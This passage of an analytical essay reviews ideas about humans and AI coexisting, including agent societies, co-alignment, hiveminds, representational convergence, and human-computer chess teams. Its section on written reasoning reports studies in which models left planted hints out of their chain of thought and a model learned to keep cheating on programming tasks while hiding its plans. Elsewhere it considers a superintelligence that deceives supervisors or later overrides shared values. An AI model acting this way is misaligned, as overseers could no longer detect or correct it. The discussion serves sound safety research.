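They illustrate the second premise with a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. In that respect, the system was more intelligent than he was. In the society they foresee, eight billion people deal with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. A person might direct many agents in the morning and share one with many other people in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

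The fourth premise rests on experiments that Evans and Agüera y Arcas carried out with others. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They gave the same problems to ordinary models built from the same base models. Another language model labelled the reasoning for signs of conversation, such as asking and answering questions or setting one view against another, and its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, questions and answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained repeated objections to its own steps, while the ordinary model's went straight on to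 a wrong answer.

To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues used a much smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern in its internal activity that usually accompanies surprise in conversation, as when someone says "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic problems from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Each problem required combining given numbers to reach a target, such as using 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, which can be done as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers, and the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and changes of perspective, even though neither was rewarded.

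These results are striking, but it is not clear that conversation explains them. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work and backtrack more, which a person can do alone. Models learned to write from human text, so they may just phrase self-correction as conversation. Other conversational patterns, chosen at random, raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than random patterns unrelated to conversation.

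The experiments also fit poorly with the conclusion, because they took place inside single models and involved no humans. If one model can supply a panel of critics by itself, that is a reason to think a society of separate agents is less necessary, and human members even less so. The historical premise has a similar weakness. People had to become smarter by organising because nobody could build a bigger brain, whereas AI developers can improve both the individual model and the organisation.

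Evans and colleagues offer Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse of the society they envision. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls it a "uniquely messy corpus". It also warns that the agents who appear to be involved with a paper on clawxiv, a site for papers credited to AI agents, could be a single agent and its subagents, or people pretending to be agents. If Moltbook has the same problem, its posts are weak evidence of how AI agents behave in groups, and even weaker evidence of whether those groups are intelligent.

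Evans and colleagues' proposal for keeping such a society safe does not depend on the prediction. They compare training models on human approval, the usual method, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies rely instead on institutions. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills those roles. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for AI systems, which would check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments used by the executive. This seems sensible, though auditors built on the same models as the systems they audit may overlook the same faults.

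### Values designed together

Institutions are meant to work regardless of what their members privately want. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) doubt that outside constraints would be enough for a superintelligence, because it could deceive its supervisors. They also want it to care about people, and they call their plan "super co-alignment".

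Zeng and colleagues' plan relies partly on external oversight. Automated tests would look for differences between the AI's values and people's, show where each difference arises in terms people can interpret, and correct it, while humans kept the final decision. The plan also aims to develop concern for others within the AI itself. This part draws on an account of morality in mammals in which care for offspring gradually spread to mates, kin and larger groups. Developers would first give an AI a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. It would then learn to infer what others think and to feel with them. Zeng and colleagues want developers to start early, as one does with a child, while people can still control the system. They acknowledge that an AI that understands minds better can also deceive people better, which is one reason they keep the oversight.

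Once AI reaches human level or beyond, it would join people in designing the values of a shared society. Zeng and colleagues' draft principles include that people would respect the privacy of AI systems, AI systems would behave altruistically and keep people safe, and both would trust each other. They admit that nothing guarantees harmony between humans and a superintelligence. But they write that the superintelligence would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with people if both managed to design shared values and align with them.

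An AI with good reason to follow values it wrote with people might still not follow them. It might help to write them because cooperation is useful while people can still restrict it. It might accept them sincerely but override them when they conflict with something it wants more, as governments break treaties they helped to draft. Or its values might change later. Zeng and colleagues' own reasoning makes this last possibility hard to dismiss. They see no reason why a superintelligence would keep to conventional human values, since it would be able and willing to improve on them. A more capable successor could replace the values designed with people for the same reason.

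An AI that helped to write the rules would still have some reason to follow them. It would probably have made them easier for itself to follow, and if they protected its existence, it would have something to lose. That incentive shrinks as the AI comes to need less from people, so the plan's success depends mainly on the empathy the AI acquired earlier and much less on the joint design of the rules. The evidence for artificial empathy is thin. Zeng and colleagues cite experiments in which agents put others' interests before their own in dilemmas, and describe these as an initial demonstration.

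Under their plan, human values should also adapt. If the AI is far more persuasive than people are, the two might come to agree because it has talked people into its view. A better test than agreement would be whether people could reject one of the AI's proposals and have that decision remain in effect.

### The hivemind society

Evans and Zeng both imagine a society of distinct members, but the philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen defend a much tighter union in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*. Their paper is mainly about people joining one another through technology, and its argument would work without any AI members. In their broad sense, a hivemind is any group of individuals who together form a further agent with some moral significance, as a couple or a company might. In the narrow sense, the individuals have dissolved into the collective and no longer have moral value of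 their own. Members can be united to varying degrees in their reasoning, by sharing beliefs and intentions, or in their experience, by seeing and feeling the same things.

Danaher and Petersen begin by arguing for openness. Most white men in eighteenth-century Europe probably accepted slavery, so people today should allow that their own commitment to individualism may be mistaken. This is equally a reason to consider any other way of life, including terrible ones, so Danaher and Petersen add arguments that a hivemind would be good. They argue that it would allow closer intimacy than separate minds can achieve. It would also solve more problems, just as modern science already needs large teams. People without a sharp boundary between themselves and others would have less reason to favour themselves, and they could find meaning in a larger whole that might outlive them.

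The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues on practical grounds that the human body is the basic kind of agent. A body can carry out only one plan at a time, so the motives inside it have to produce a single plan. Danaher and Petersen reply that technology might change this, which Korsgaard concedes. They also cite the philosopher Galen Strawson, who reports that he experiences himself as a succession of short-lived selves. His case does not show that several bodies could deliberate as one, because his selves follow one another in a single body and each makes up its own mind. The appeal to technology is better, though it relies on links between brains far richer than any that exist.

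Critics may also point to communist states, which sacrificed millions of people in the name of the group. Danaher and Petersen answer that those states were not trying to build a group mind and that they used force, whereas a hivemind should admit only volunteers. Nobody can validly agree to become a slave, but they think joining a hivemind is different, because a slave keeps her sense of self but loses her freedom. If joining means dissolving the self, they think it is closer to voluntary euthanasia. They advise trying a moderate form before taking any irreversible step. That is prudent, but a trial might change what a person wants, in which case her wish to stay would be poor evidence that she was right to join.

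Dissent poses a harder problem. Danaher and Petersen observe that most states contain too much discord to count as single agents, so on their account disagreement makes a society less of a hivemind. Yet disagreement also helps groups solve problems, so a hivemind whose members all believed the same things would lose some of the ability that was supposed to justify it. Heylighen rejects the uniform collective of science fiction for this reason. He cites the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's principle that a system needs responses as varied as the disturbances it faces, and concludes that a superorganism should encourage its members to choose their own paths. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently when some ants leave the trail.

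In a society of separate people, dissenters can resign, publish their case or work somewhere else, so a minority can keep developing an idea for years after the majority has rejected it. A defender of the hivemind could say that it could argue with itself, just as one person often holds conflicting beliefs, but it would have no separate dissenters who could leave or publish on their own.

### From solving problems to having goals

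Heylighen's *The Global Brain* defines distributed intelligence as an ability to solve problems that emerges from the coordinated interactions of many people and their technology. That definition does not include goals, so the claim that a network has them needs a separate argument. Much writing on global brains concludes that a network is an intelligence with goals because it solves problems no member could solve.

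An organism compares what it perceives with a preferred state and acts to reduce the difference. In an earlier paper, Heylighen finds the same loop in a market. Demand is the preferred state, and the price reflects how far supply falls short of it. When a good becomes scarce, its price rises, producers make more of it, and the price falls again. The market therefore has a goal, satisfying demand, although nobody is in charge.

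A thermostat also has a goal in this sense. A group agent in List and Pettit's sense also needs consistent judgements. Demand is only the sum of what buyers want and can pay for, and nothing ensures that it is consistent. Heylighen himself notes that markets fail to account for pollution until a government steps in. Natural selection is a clearer counterexample, since without wanting anything it produced the eye, which no animal could have designed.

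To show that the network has goals of its own, we would need evidence that it pursues an end its members' wants cannot explain, and that it finds a new route when someone blocks the old one. Some organised parts of society may pass this test. A company can keep to a policy that most of its staff dislike, and a large group of AI agents under one set of instructions might do the same. But the whole network's success at solving problems is not evidence that it has goals. A network without goals could still be dangerous. A financial crash can harm millions of people without anyone intending it, and there is nobody to negotiate with to stop it.

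### Members or inhabitants

Heylighen's model also offers a fairly exact test of whether such a collective needs people. He calls a system living if its parts keep producing one another. At present people need tools, farms and hospitals to raise more people, and machines need people to build more machines. Heylighen writes that if some of the parts could produce everything they needed by themselves, they would form an independent system rather than a mere component. Machines would therefore be such a system if they ever did all the mining, design, building and repair that machines require. They could then continue without people, though people might still live among them, and live well.

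In Heylighen's model, demand sets society's goals, so people might still matter as the source of demand. But demand comes from whoever can pay. Heylighen already imagined software that would choose and order products, and if AI systems could own money, their purchases would count the same as anyone else's. How much people shape society's goals would then depend on property law.

Moravec did not expect people to remain useful parts of Metaman for long. He noted that Stock first suggests that humans will belong to Metaman indefinitely, but later describes technologies that will probably reshape or replace them. He thought automation was already pushing people out of productive work in 1993, and that they could hope for "a comfortable retirement" or for help in turning themselves into something more useful.

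Evans and colleagues insist that humans will continue to fill roles alongside AI agents. But their principle for designing institutions is that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to do the job, which opens each role to any machine that can perform it. Their courtroom example includes a counterexample to this principle, because a jury's authority depends partly on who the jurors are. A defendant entitled to the judgement of fellow citizens would not get it from a panel of machines, however accurate their verdicts. Humans would be sure of a place only in roles of that kind, and people would have to create those roles and keep them closed to machines.

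## Compatible reasoning and mutual comprehension

A role reserved for people protects them only if they can understand the work it involves. Jurors who can't understand the evidence end up deferring to the expert who presents it, and people who work beside much more capable machines could end up deferring to the machines in the same way. Whether they do depends on two conditions that are easy to confuse. Compatible reasoning means that each partner can use the other's concepts and conclusions in its own thinking. Mutual comprehension means that each partner understands enough of the other's reasons to judge and correct them.

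Biologists' work with AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of compatible reasoning without mutual comprehension. Biologists reason from its predictions when they design experiments and drugs, but nobody can explain why it places a particular loop of a protein where it does. A biologist who doubts the placement has to test it in the laboratory because she cannot check the network's reasoning for mistakes.

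A person can also understand an AI's reasoning but be unable to accept its conclusion. Suppose a hospital's AI system ranks patients for a donated kidney and explains that the ranking is designed to maximise the total years of life that donated kidneys provide, which tends to put younger patients first. A surgeon follows every step, but she believes that whoever has waited longest has the strongest claim, so she cannot adopt the ranking. She may still use the system's estimates of how long each patient would live with the kidney, since they do not depend on the standard she rejects. Partners' reasoning can therefore be compatible for some conclusions and not for others.

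Humans and AI systems have to understand each other, which is probably easier for the AI. Developers train language models on an enormous record of people explaining themselves, but people have no comparable record of how the models arrive at their answers.

### Comparing what models represent

Most of the evidence on compatibility concerns what happens inside models. A model turns each picture or sentence it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Inputs that the model treats as alike get similar lists. To compare two models, researchers check whether both treat the same inputs as alike. For example, if one model's list for a beagle is similar to its list for a poodle and very different from its list for a bridge, they check whether the same is true of the other model. They cannot compare the two models' lists number by number, because the lists may differ in length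 and the tenth number in one does not correspond to the tenth in the other.

One common measure counts shared neighbours. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use a set of captioned pictures. For each picture, they list the ten other pictures that the vision model places nearest to it, and the ten other pictures whose captions the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten that appear on both lists. With 1,024 pairs, two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and two models that always agreed would score 1.

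Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses every pair of inputs, not only close neighbours. For each of two models, researchers tabulate how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs. They then subtract the averages and calculate how well the two tables match. Two models can share all their neighbours and still have a low CKA if the distances between the other inputs differ.

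### The convergence hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that AI models are converging on one shared representation of reality as they grow. If all capable minds converged in this way, even a superintelligence would categorize the world much as people do, which would greatly help a partnership between people and machines.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. Better language models also represented things more like vision models did, even when the two had learned from entirely different kinds of data. The title refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and text are like shadows of one world, and a good enough model would recover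 that world.

Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. A larger model is more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones. They also proved convergence for an idealised world, in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one piece of text. A model in this world learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. It does this best by making the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

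PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*)) ]

If *a* and *b* each occur in 5 per cent of moments and are independent, they will coincide in 0.25 per cent. If they actually coincide in 1 per cent, that is four times as often as chance predicts, and their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4. A vision model and a language model trained on observations of the same events would learn the same rates of coincidence, and therefore the same similarities.

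Pictures and text do not correspond one to one. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to see one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this. They also acknowledged that their vision and language models reached a score of only 0.16, which is well above chance but means the models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. They left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. They also noted that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so models may come to resemble people by design, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

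### How far the models agree

Later work has challenged both the trend and its meaning. Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated models get higher CKA scores by chance if their lists of numbers are longer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of layers compared. Larger models have longer lists and more layers, so their scores would go up even if nothing converged.

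To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recorded how high the score went by luck. They then counted only what exceeded a threshold near the top of those results:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The correction reduces an observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 to about 0.17, and sets anything below the threshold to zero. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

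Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think this conclusion goes too far. They show that correcting the best match over all layers can by itself remove a trend. When they instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA remained. They consider it an open question whether models converge on a shared overall layout.

The agreement about neighbours is also coarser than it first appeared. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model given a picture of a car may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement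 score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable only when they set the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the collection. They also found that among recent language models, the more capable ones no longer agree more closely with vision models.

Shi and colleagues reply that matching the ten nearest of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching the ten nearest of 1,024, and that this explains at least part of the fall. Koepke and colleagues would accept that the test is stricter, but they found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data passed it. The vision and language models therefore seem to represent broad categories similarly but details differently. That degree of similarity between a human and a machine would be enough for conversation, but it may not be enough for research, which often depends on distinctions within a category.

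Models that represent a question similarly may still answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 openly available language models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most solved.

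These figures call for caution because Usama and Chang also found that models with random, untrained weights scored higher against one another than trained models did. A high CKA can evidently come from a shared architecture rather than from anything learned. The drop from early to late layers is harder to dismiss, since it occurred in nearly every pair. Mathematics was an exception to the pattern by difficulty, as models were most alike on the problems they solved. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. This is a guess made after the fact, but if it is right, people should expect machines to reason most like them in subjects that allow few correct methods.

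A further philosophical objection comes from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which argues that similarity measures cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a model responds to horses, and also to cows on a dark night. It might stand for "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might stand for "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be correct. Two models with the same response would match perfectly in either case, so finding out which concept a partner has would require seeing how the partner uses it.

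"Model stitching" is a more direct test for pairs of models. Researchers feed the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another through a simple, trained connecting function. If the combined network works, the second network has used the first one's representation. Huh and colleagues cite experiments in which a single linear function connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to caption pictures. Partners can therefore reason compatibly with different representations, provided there is a good translation between them. No one can stitch a network to a person, so humans and AI have to use language as the translation.

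### Comparing models with people

For a partnership, similarity between models and people matters more than similarity between models, and the evidence for it is somewhat encouraging. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes evidence that language models' representations of captions match the brain activity of people looking at the pictures described. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared human brain activity with more than 600 models and found that, during training, models came to resemble the brain before their performance improved. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026), the vision models that resembled one another most also tended to resemble the brain most and perform best on new data.

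All of this evidence is correlational. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing cause and effect. The experiment trained models to predict brain activity badly while keeping them good at predicting text. These models did worse on tests of linguistic competence, especially those concerning meaning and grammar, so resemblance to the brain seems to contribute to that competence.

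But that resemblance may not extend to the abilities in which machines are pulling ahead. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language network rose with their command of linguistic rules and levelled off early. According to the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), however, larger models should match brain data better if the convergence hypothesis is right and brains share the representation on which models converge.

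Researchers can also compare models with people by their behaviour, without deciding which part of a model corresponds to which part of a brain. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 everyday things such as lions, banjos and cars. They used 35,000 judgements from each model to build a map of its concepts, then compared it with a map based on 4.7 million judgements by more than 12,000 people. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better, while model size, measured by number of parameters, had little influence.

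If that result holds for larger models, whether a model has human-like concepts depends partly on how developers train it, not just on how capable it is. Developers could then preserve those concepts on purpose or lose them without noticing. But lions and banjos are concepts that people already have, so the comparison provides no evidence about concepts that only a superhuman system would need.

### The 1998 debate

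Vinge had already raised the question of whether people could understand such a system at all in his 1993 essay. He wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because they could not imagine what minds greater than their own would do. He distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, which would differ in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live a thousand years without reaching one human insight.

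Members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, discussed the subject in September 1998, and Vinge was among those who replied (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hal Finney began with the common analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects, which seems to imply that people will understand nothing about posthumans. He objected that insects understand nothing at all, so the comparison has to use something they can do. Insects have a built-in model of the world that predicts human behaviour quite well in its own terms. Butterflies, for example, avoid large animals, some of which do try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived among people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some of what posthumans do without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

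This is a good answer to the claim that posthumans would be entirely unpredictable. But it falls far short of mutual comprehension, because a butterfly that can stay out of a person's way still cannot find a flaw in her plans.

Vinge's own claim was more modest than the analogy. He wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", but he still speculated about it, usually after admitting that he was in no position to. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped for a claim specific enough to criticise, but gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson's posts disputed how fast growth would be, not whether people could understand the new minds. But his complaint about vagueness applies here too, since "less understandable" doesn't specify how much people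 would still understand or whether they would understand what they needed to.

Damien Sullivan argued that the supposedly incomprehensible future had already arrived. By his account, no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and chief executives make decisions based on more information than any mind could process. This suggests that comprehension can be divided among many people, each of whom understands one part. But somebody understands each part of an aircraft and can explain it to the engineer responsible for the next. If machines designed the parts and the connections between them, there might be components that no human understood.

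Mike Lorrey thought the singularity was more like a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. He argued that people will understand more as they amplify their intelligence, so the incomprehensible will always lie ahead of them. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. But he expected the change to be about as large as that from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He also compared it to an embryo growing into a child, which it seems odd to call mere enhancement. Lorrey's argument works only for people whose own thinking improves along with the machines', and that improvement is the part of co-superintelligence with the least evidence.

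In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger case for human understanding. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained and limited only by speed and memory, which technology can extend. Unlike Vinge's dog, a human can write down an argument, invent notation for it and work through it one step at a time. Even if Deutsch is right, the limits of speed and memory matter a great deal. Someone who checks one step a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, gets through 120,000 steps a year. An argument of ten million steps would take her about 83 years, and by the end she might remember too little of the beginning to say why the conclusion was true.

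### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have used chess to test, on a small scale, whether people can learn ideas from a superhuman machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became much stronger than any human player. It might therefore have developed concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried to find such concepts and teach them to people.

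They treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation, so that a position can have more or less of it. To find such directions, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction that consistently separated the two. From the many candidates this produced, they kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. It was new if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in games between strong human players.

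Four of the world's leading grandmasters took part in the last stage. They first solved puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, then studied similar puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new ones. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start, though the size of the improvement varied considerably.

This is the best available evidence that people can learn something from a machine that surpasses them, in a field where it did not learn from them. However, only four grandmasters took part, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from a greater willingness to consider strange moves. The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than explanations, so finding the machine's move more often does not show that they understood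 the reasons for it, let alone that they could have corrected the machine. The teachability filter had also removed the concepts that a weaker copy of AlphaZero could not learn, which are presumably the ones people would find hardest.

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model can talk to the learner. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, and four co-authors propose building on this ability in *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internals without the model's help. Under the proposal, the model would act as a teacher, estimating what its user knows and believes and choosing its explanations accordingly. It would succeed only if the user came to understand it better. The user might then learn concepts that no human knew before.

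The proposal depends on the model being a cooperative teacher. Kim and her co-authors accept that it is less suitable for high-stakes situations in which a model may be deceptive, because a model that can predict what will convince users can also mislead them more easily. They also expect success to be hard to measure, since the user is part of the system under test. Users' sense of having understood would be weak evidence. Better tests would be to have users solve new problems without the model, or to insert errors into its explanations and count how many they find.

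### Checking a result and understanding it

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks every step. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether they are trustworthy.

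If the kernel is sound and nobody has slipped in an extra assumption, the formal statement is true given the accepted axioms. Mathematicians can build on it straight away, even if they cannot follow the proof. The manuscripts without formal proofs lack this assurance, and OpenAI warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what the accompanying text claims. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negatives. Someone who overlooks this may prove a different theorem from the one she intended. An author can also prove something about all objects with a certain property when no such objects exist, which makes the theorem true but empty. A human who understands the subject therefore has to read the definitions and the statement, though not necessarily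 the proof. Even that takes considerable time when there are hundreds of manuscripts.

Formal checking also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston discussed the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which relied on a large computer calculation. He thought the controversy over it arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts that the theorem was correct. Mathematicians use that understanding to see which assumptions matter, how widely a method applies, and what to try next.

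A mathematician can understand the main idea of a proof and still miss a gap in its details, as referees sometimes do. A person working with an AI system could therefore study the main idea and leave a proof assistant's kernel to check the details. This requires a proof whose main idea is short enough to explain, and nobody has shown that every important theorem has such a proof.

### Written reasoning as a guide

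Outside mathematics, there is rarely a kernel that can check a machine's reasoning, so people have to judge it more directly. They can read a reasoning model's chain of thought, which is the text it writes before it answers. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from many laboratories and universities called this a new but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On hard problems, a model may need the text as working memory, in which case it has to write out important steps that a person or another program can read.

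Korbak and colleagues describe several ways people could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so the text may drift away from ordinary language. If developers penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide it. New designs might also let models reason entirely in numbers, without text. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning and to consider this when deciding how to train and deploy the model.

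Experiments from the same year show that the text is not always a full record of a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic planted hints to the answer in test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. At OpenAI, Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its plan to do so. When they trained it with a penalty for writing such plans, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning them.

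Those rates come from models that developers replaced long ago, and the rates for current models may be higher or lower. The penalty experiment has more lasting importance because it shows that pressure to make reasoning look acceptable can make it less informative. Reasoning text is still useful for catching misbehaviour, since a model sometimes writes down a plan to cheat, but the absence of such a plan is less reliable as evidence that the model is behaving well. The text can also fail to help readers understand the model, because they may follow every sentence of an explanation that leaves out the factor that decided the answer.

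### As the gap widens

Compatible reasoning can survive a wider gap in capability than mutual comprehension can, wherever people can check an answer much more easily than they can find it. For example, confirming by hand that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is quicker than finding the two factors, and the difference grows with the size of the numbers. Formal proofs are similar, as are many engineering designs that people can test safely. People could use such results for centuries without knowing how machines found them.

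It is much harder to check advice about which research programme will produce useful results in 20 years, or how a society should treat its minorities. People would have to accept such advice on the strength of the machine's record, and a good record on checkable questions is only indirect evidence about the others. Compatibility here also requires shared standards. The evidence on representations does little to show that people and machines share them, because two systems can place every concept in the same position and still have different goals, as the surgeon and the kidney-ranking system do.

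Comprehension is likely to weaken sooner. The grandmasters were among the best players alive and learned a few selected concepts in a game with fixed rules. A machine that produced new concepts faster than people could learn them would leave even willing students further behind each year. Better teaching would slow this, and specialists could divide the subject among themselves, as aircraft engineers do. But a person who can no longer follow the reasoning has to rely on the machine's summary, which becomes harder to verify as it leaves out more reasoning.

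People could still understand a good deal at a coarser level. A patient who knows no pharmacology can sensibly refuse a drug once she learns that it will probably leave her unable to use her hands. Similarly, people might still judge a superintelligence's plans by their consequences long after they could no longer follow its methods. That would let them correct its aims but not its arguments, and it would work only if the machine described the consequences truthfully, in terms that meant the same to both.

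## Whether the human part still adds anything

A person may be able to judge a machine's plans without being able to improve them. If her corrections do as much harm as good, the machine would do just as well without her. Defending a permanent partnership by its results therefore requires complementarity, which means that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. This applies to a research team, a mixed society and even a merged mind, whose biological part might one day contribute nothing.

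The human part adds something only if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Advocates often cite the weaker fact that people do better with AI than without it. A poor translator with an excellent translation program produces better translations than she could by herself, but if her changes only add mistakes to the program's version, her client would do better to use the program alone.

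### Chess teams of people and computers

Chess has the longest record of human-computer teams. Vinge wanted tournaments to admit them as early as 1993. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He had noticed that computers were strong where people were weak, and vice versa, so he proposed that they play as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes the first "Advanced Chess" match, which he played against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player had a PC with the chess program of his choice and a database of several million games.

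The computer caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In León, with computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are very few, but his explanation is plausible, since both players got the same help with tactics, where he was stronger. The match could not show whether a human and a computer together play better than a computer, because no computer played alone. Kasparov also thought the games were far from perfect, because the players had little time to consult the machines.

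A better test came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. The favourites included Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Another machine playing without human help reached the quarter-finals, but a grandmaster using a weaker machine "completely outclassed" it, in the words of ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

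The winner was a team called ZackS, which played so well that people suspected Kasparov was behind it. The team was two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are typical of club players. Grandmasters are usually above 2500. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" the computers to look very deeply into positions. A chess engine has to divide its time among many lines of play, so a user who can tell which line deserves more time gets a deeper analysis where it matters. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer alone and a strong human with a computer and a worse process.

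That formula became popular with people who expect humans to stay relevant as AI improves. It rests on one tournament, and winners of knockout events are usually lucky as well as good. Still, the unaided machines failed in the same event, which suggests that people were adding something eight years after a machine had beaten the world champion.

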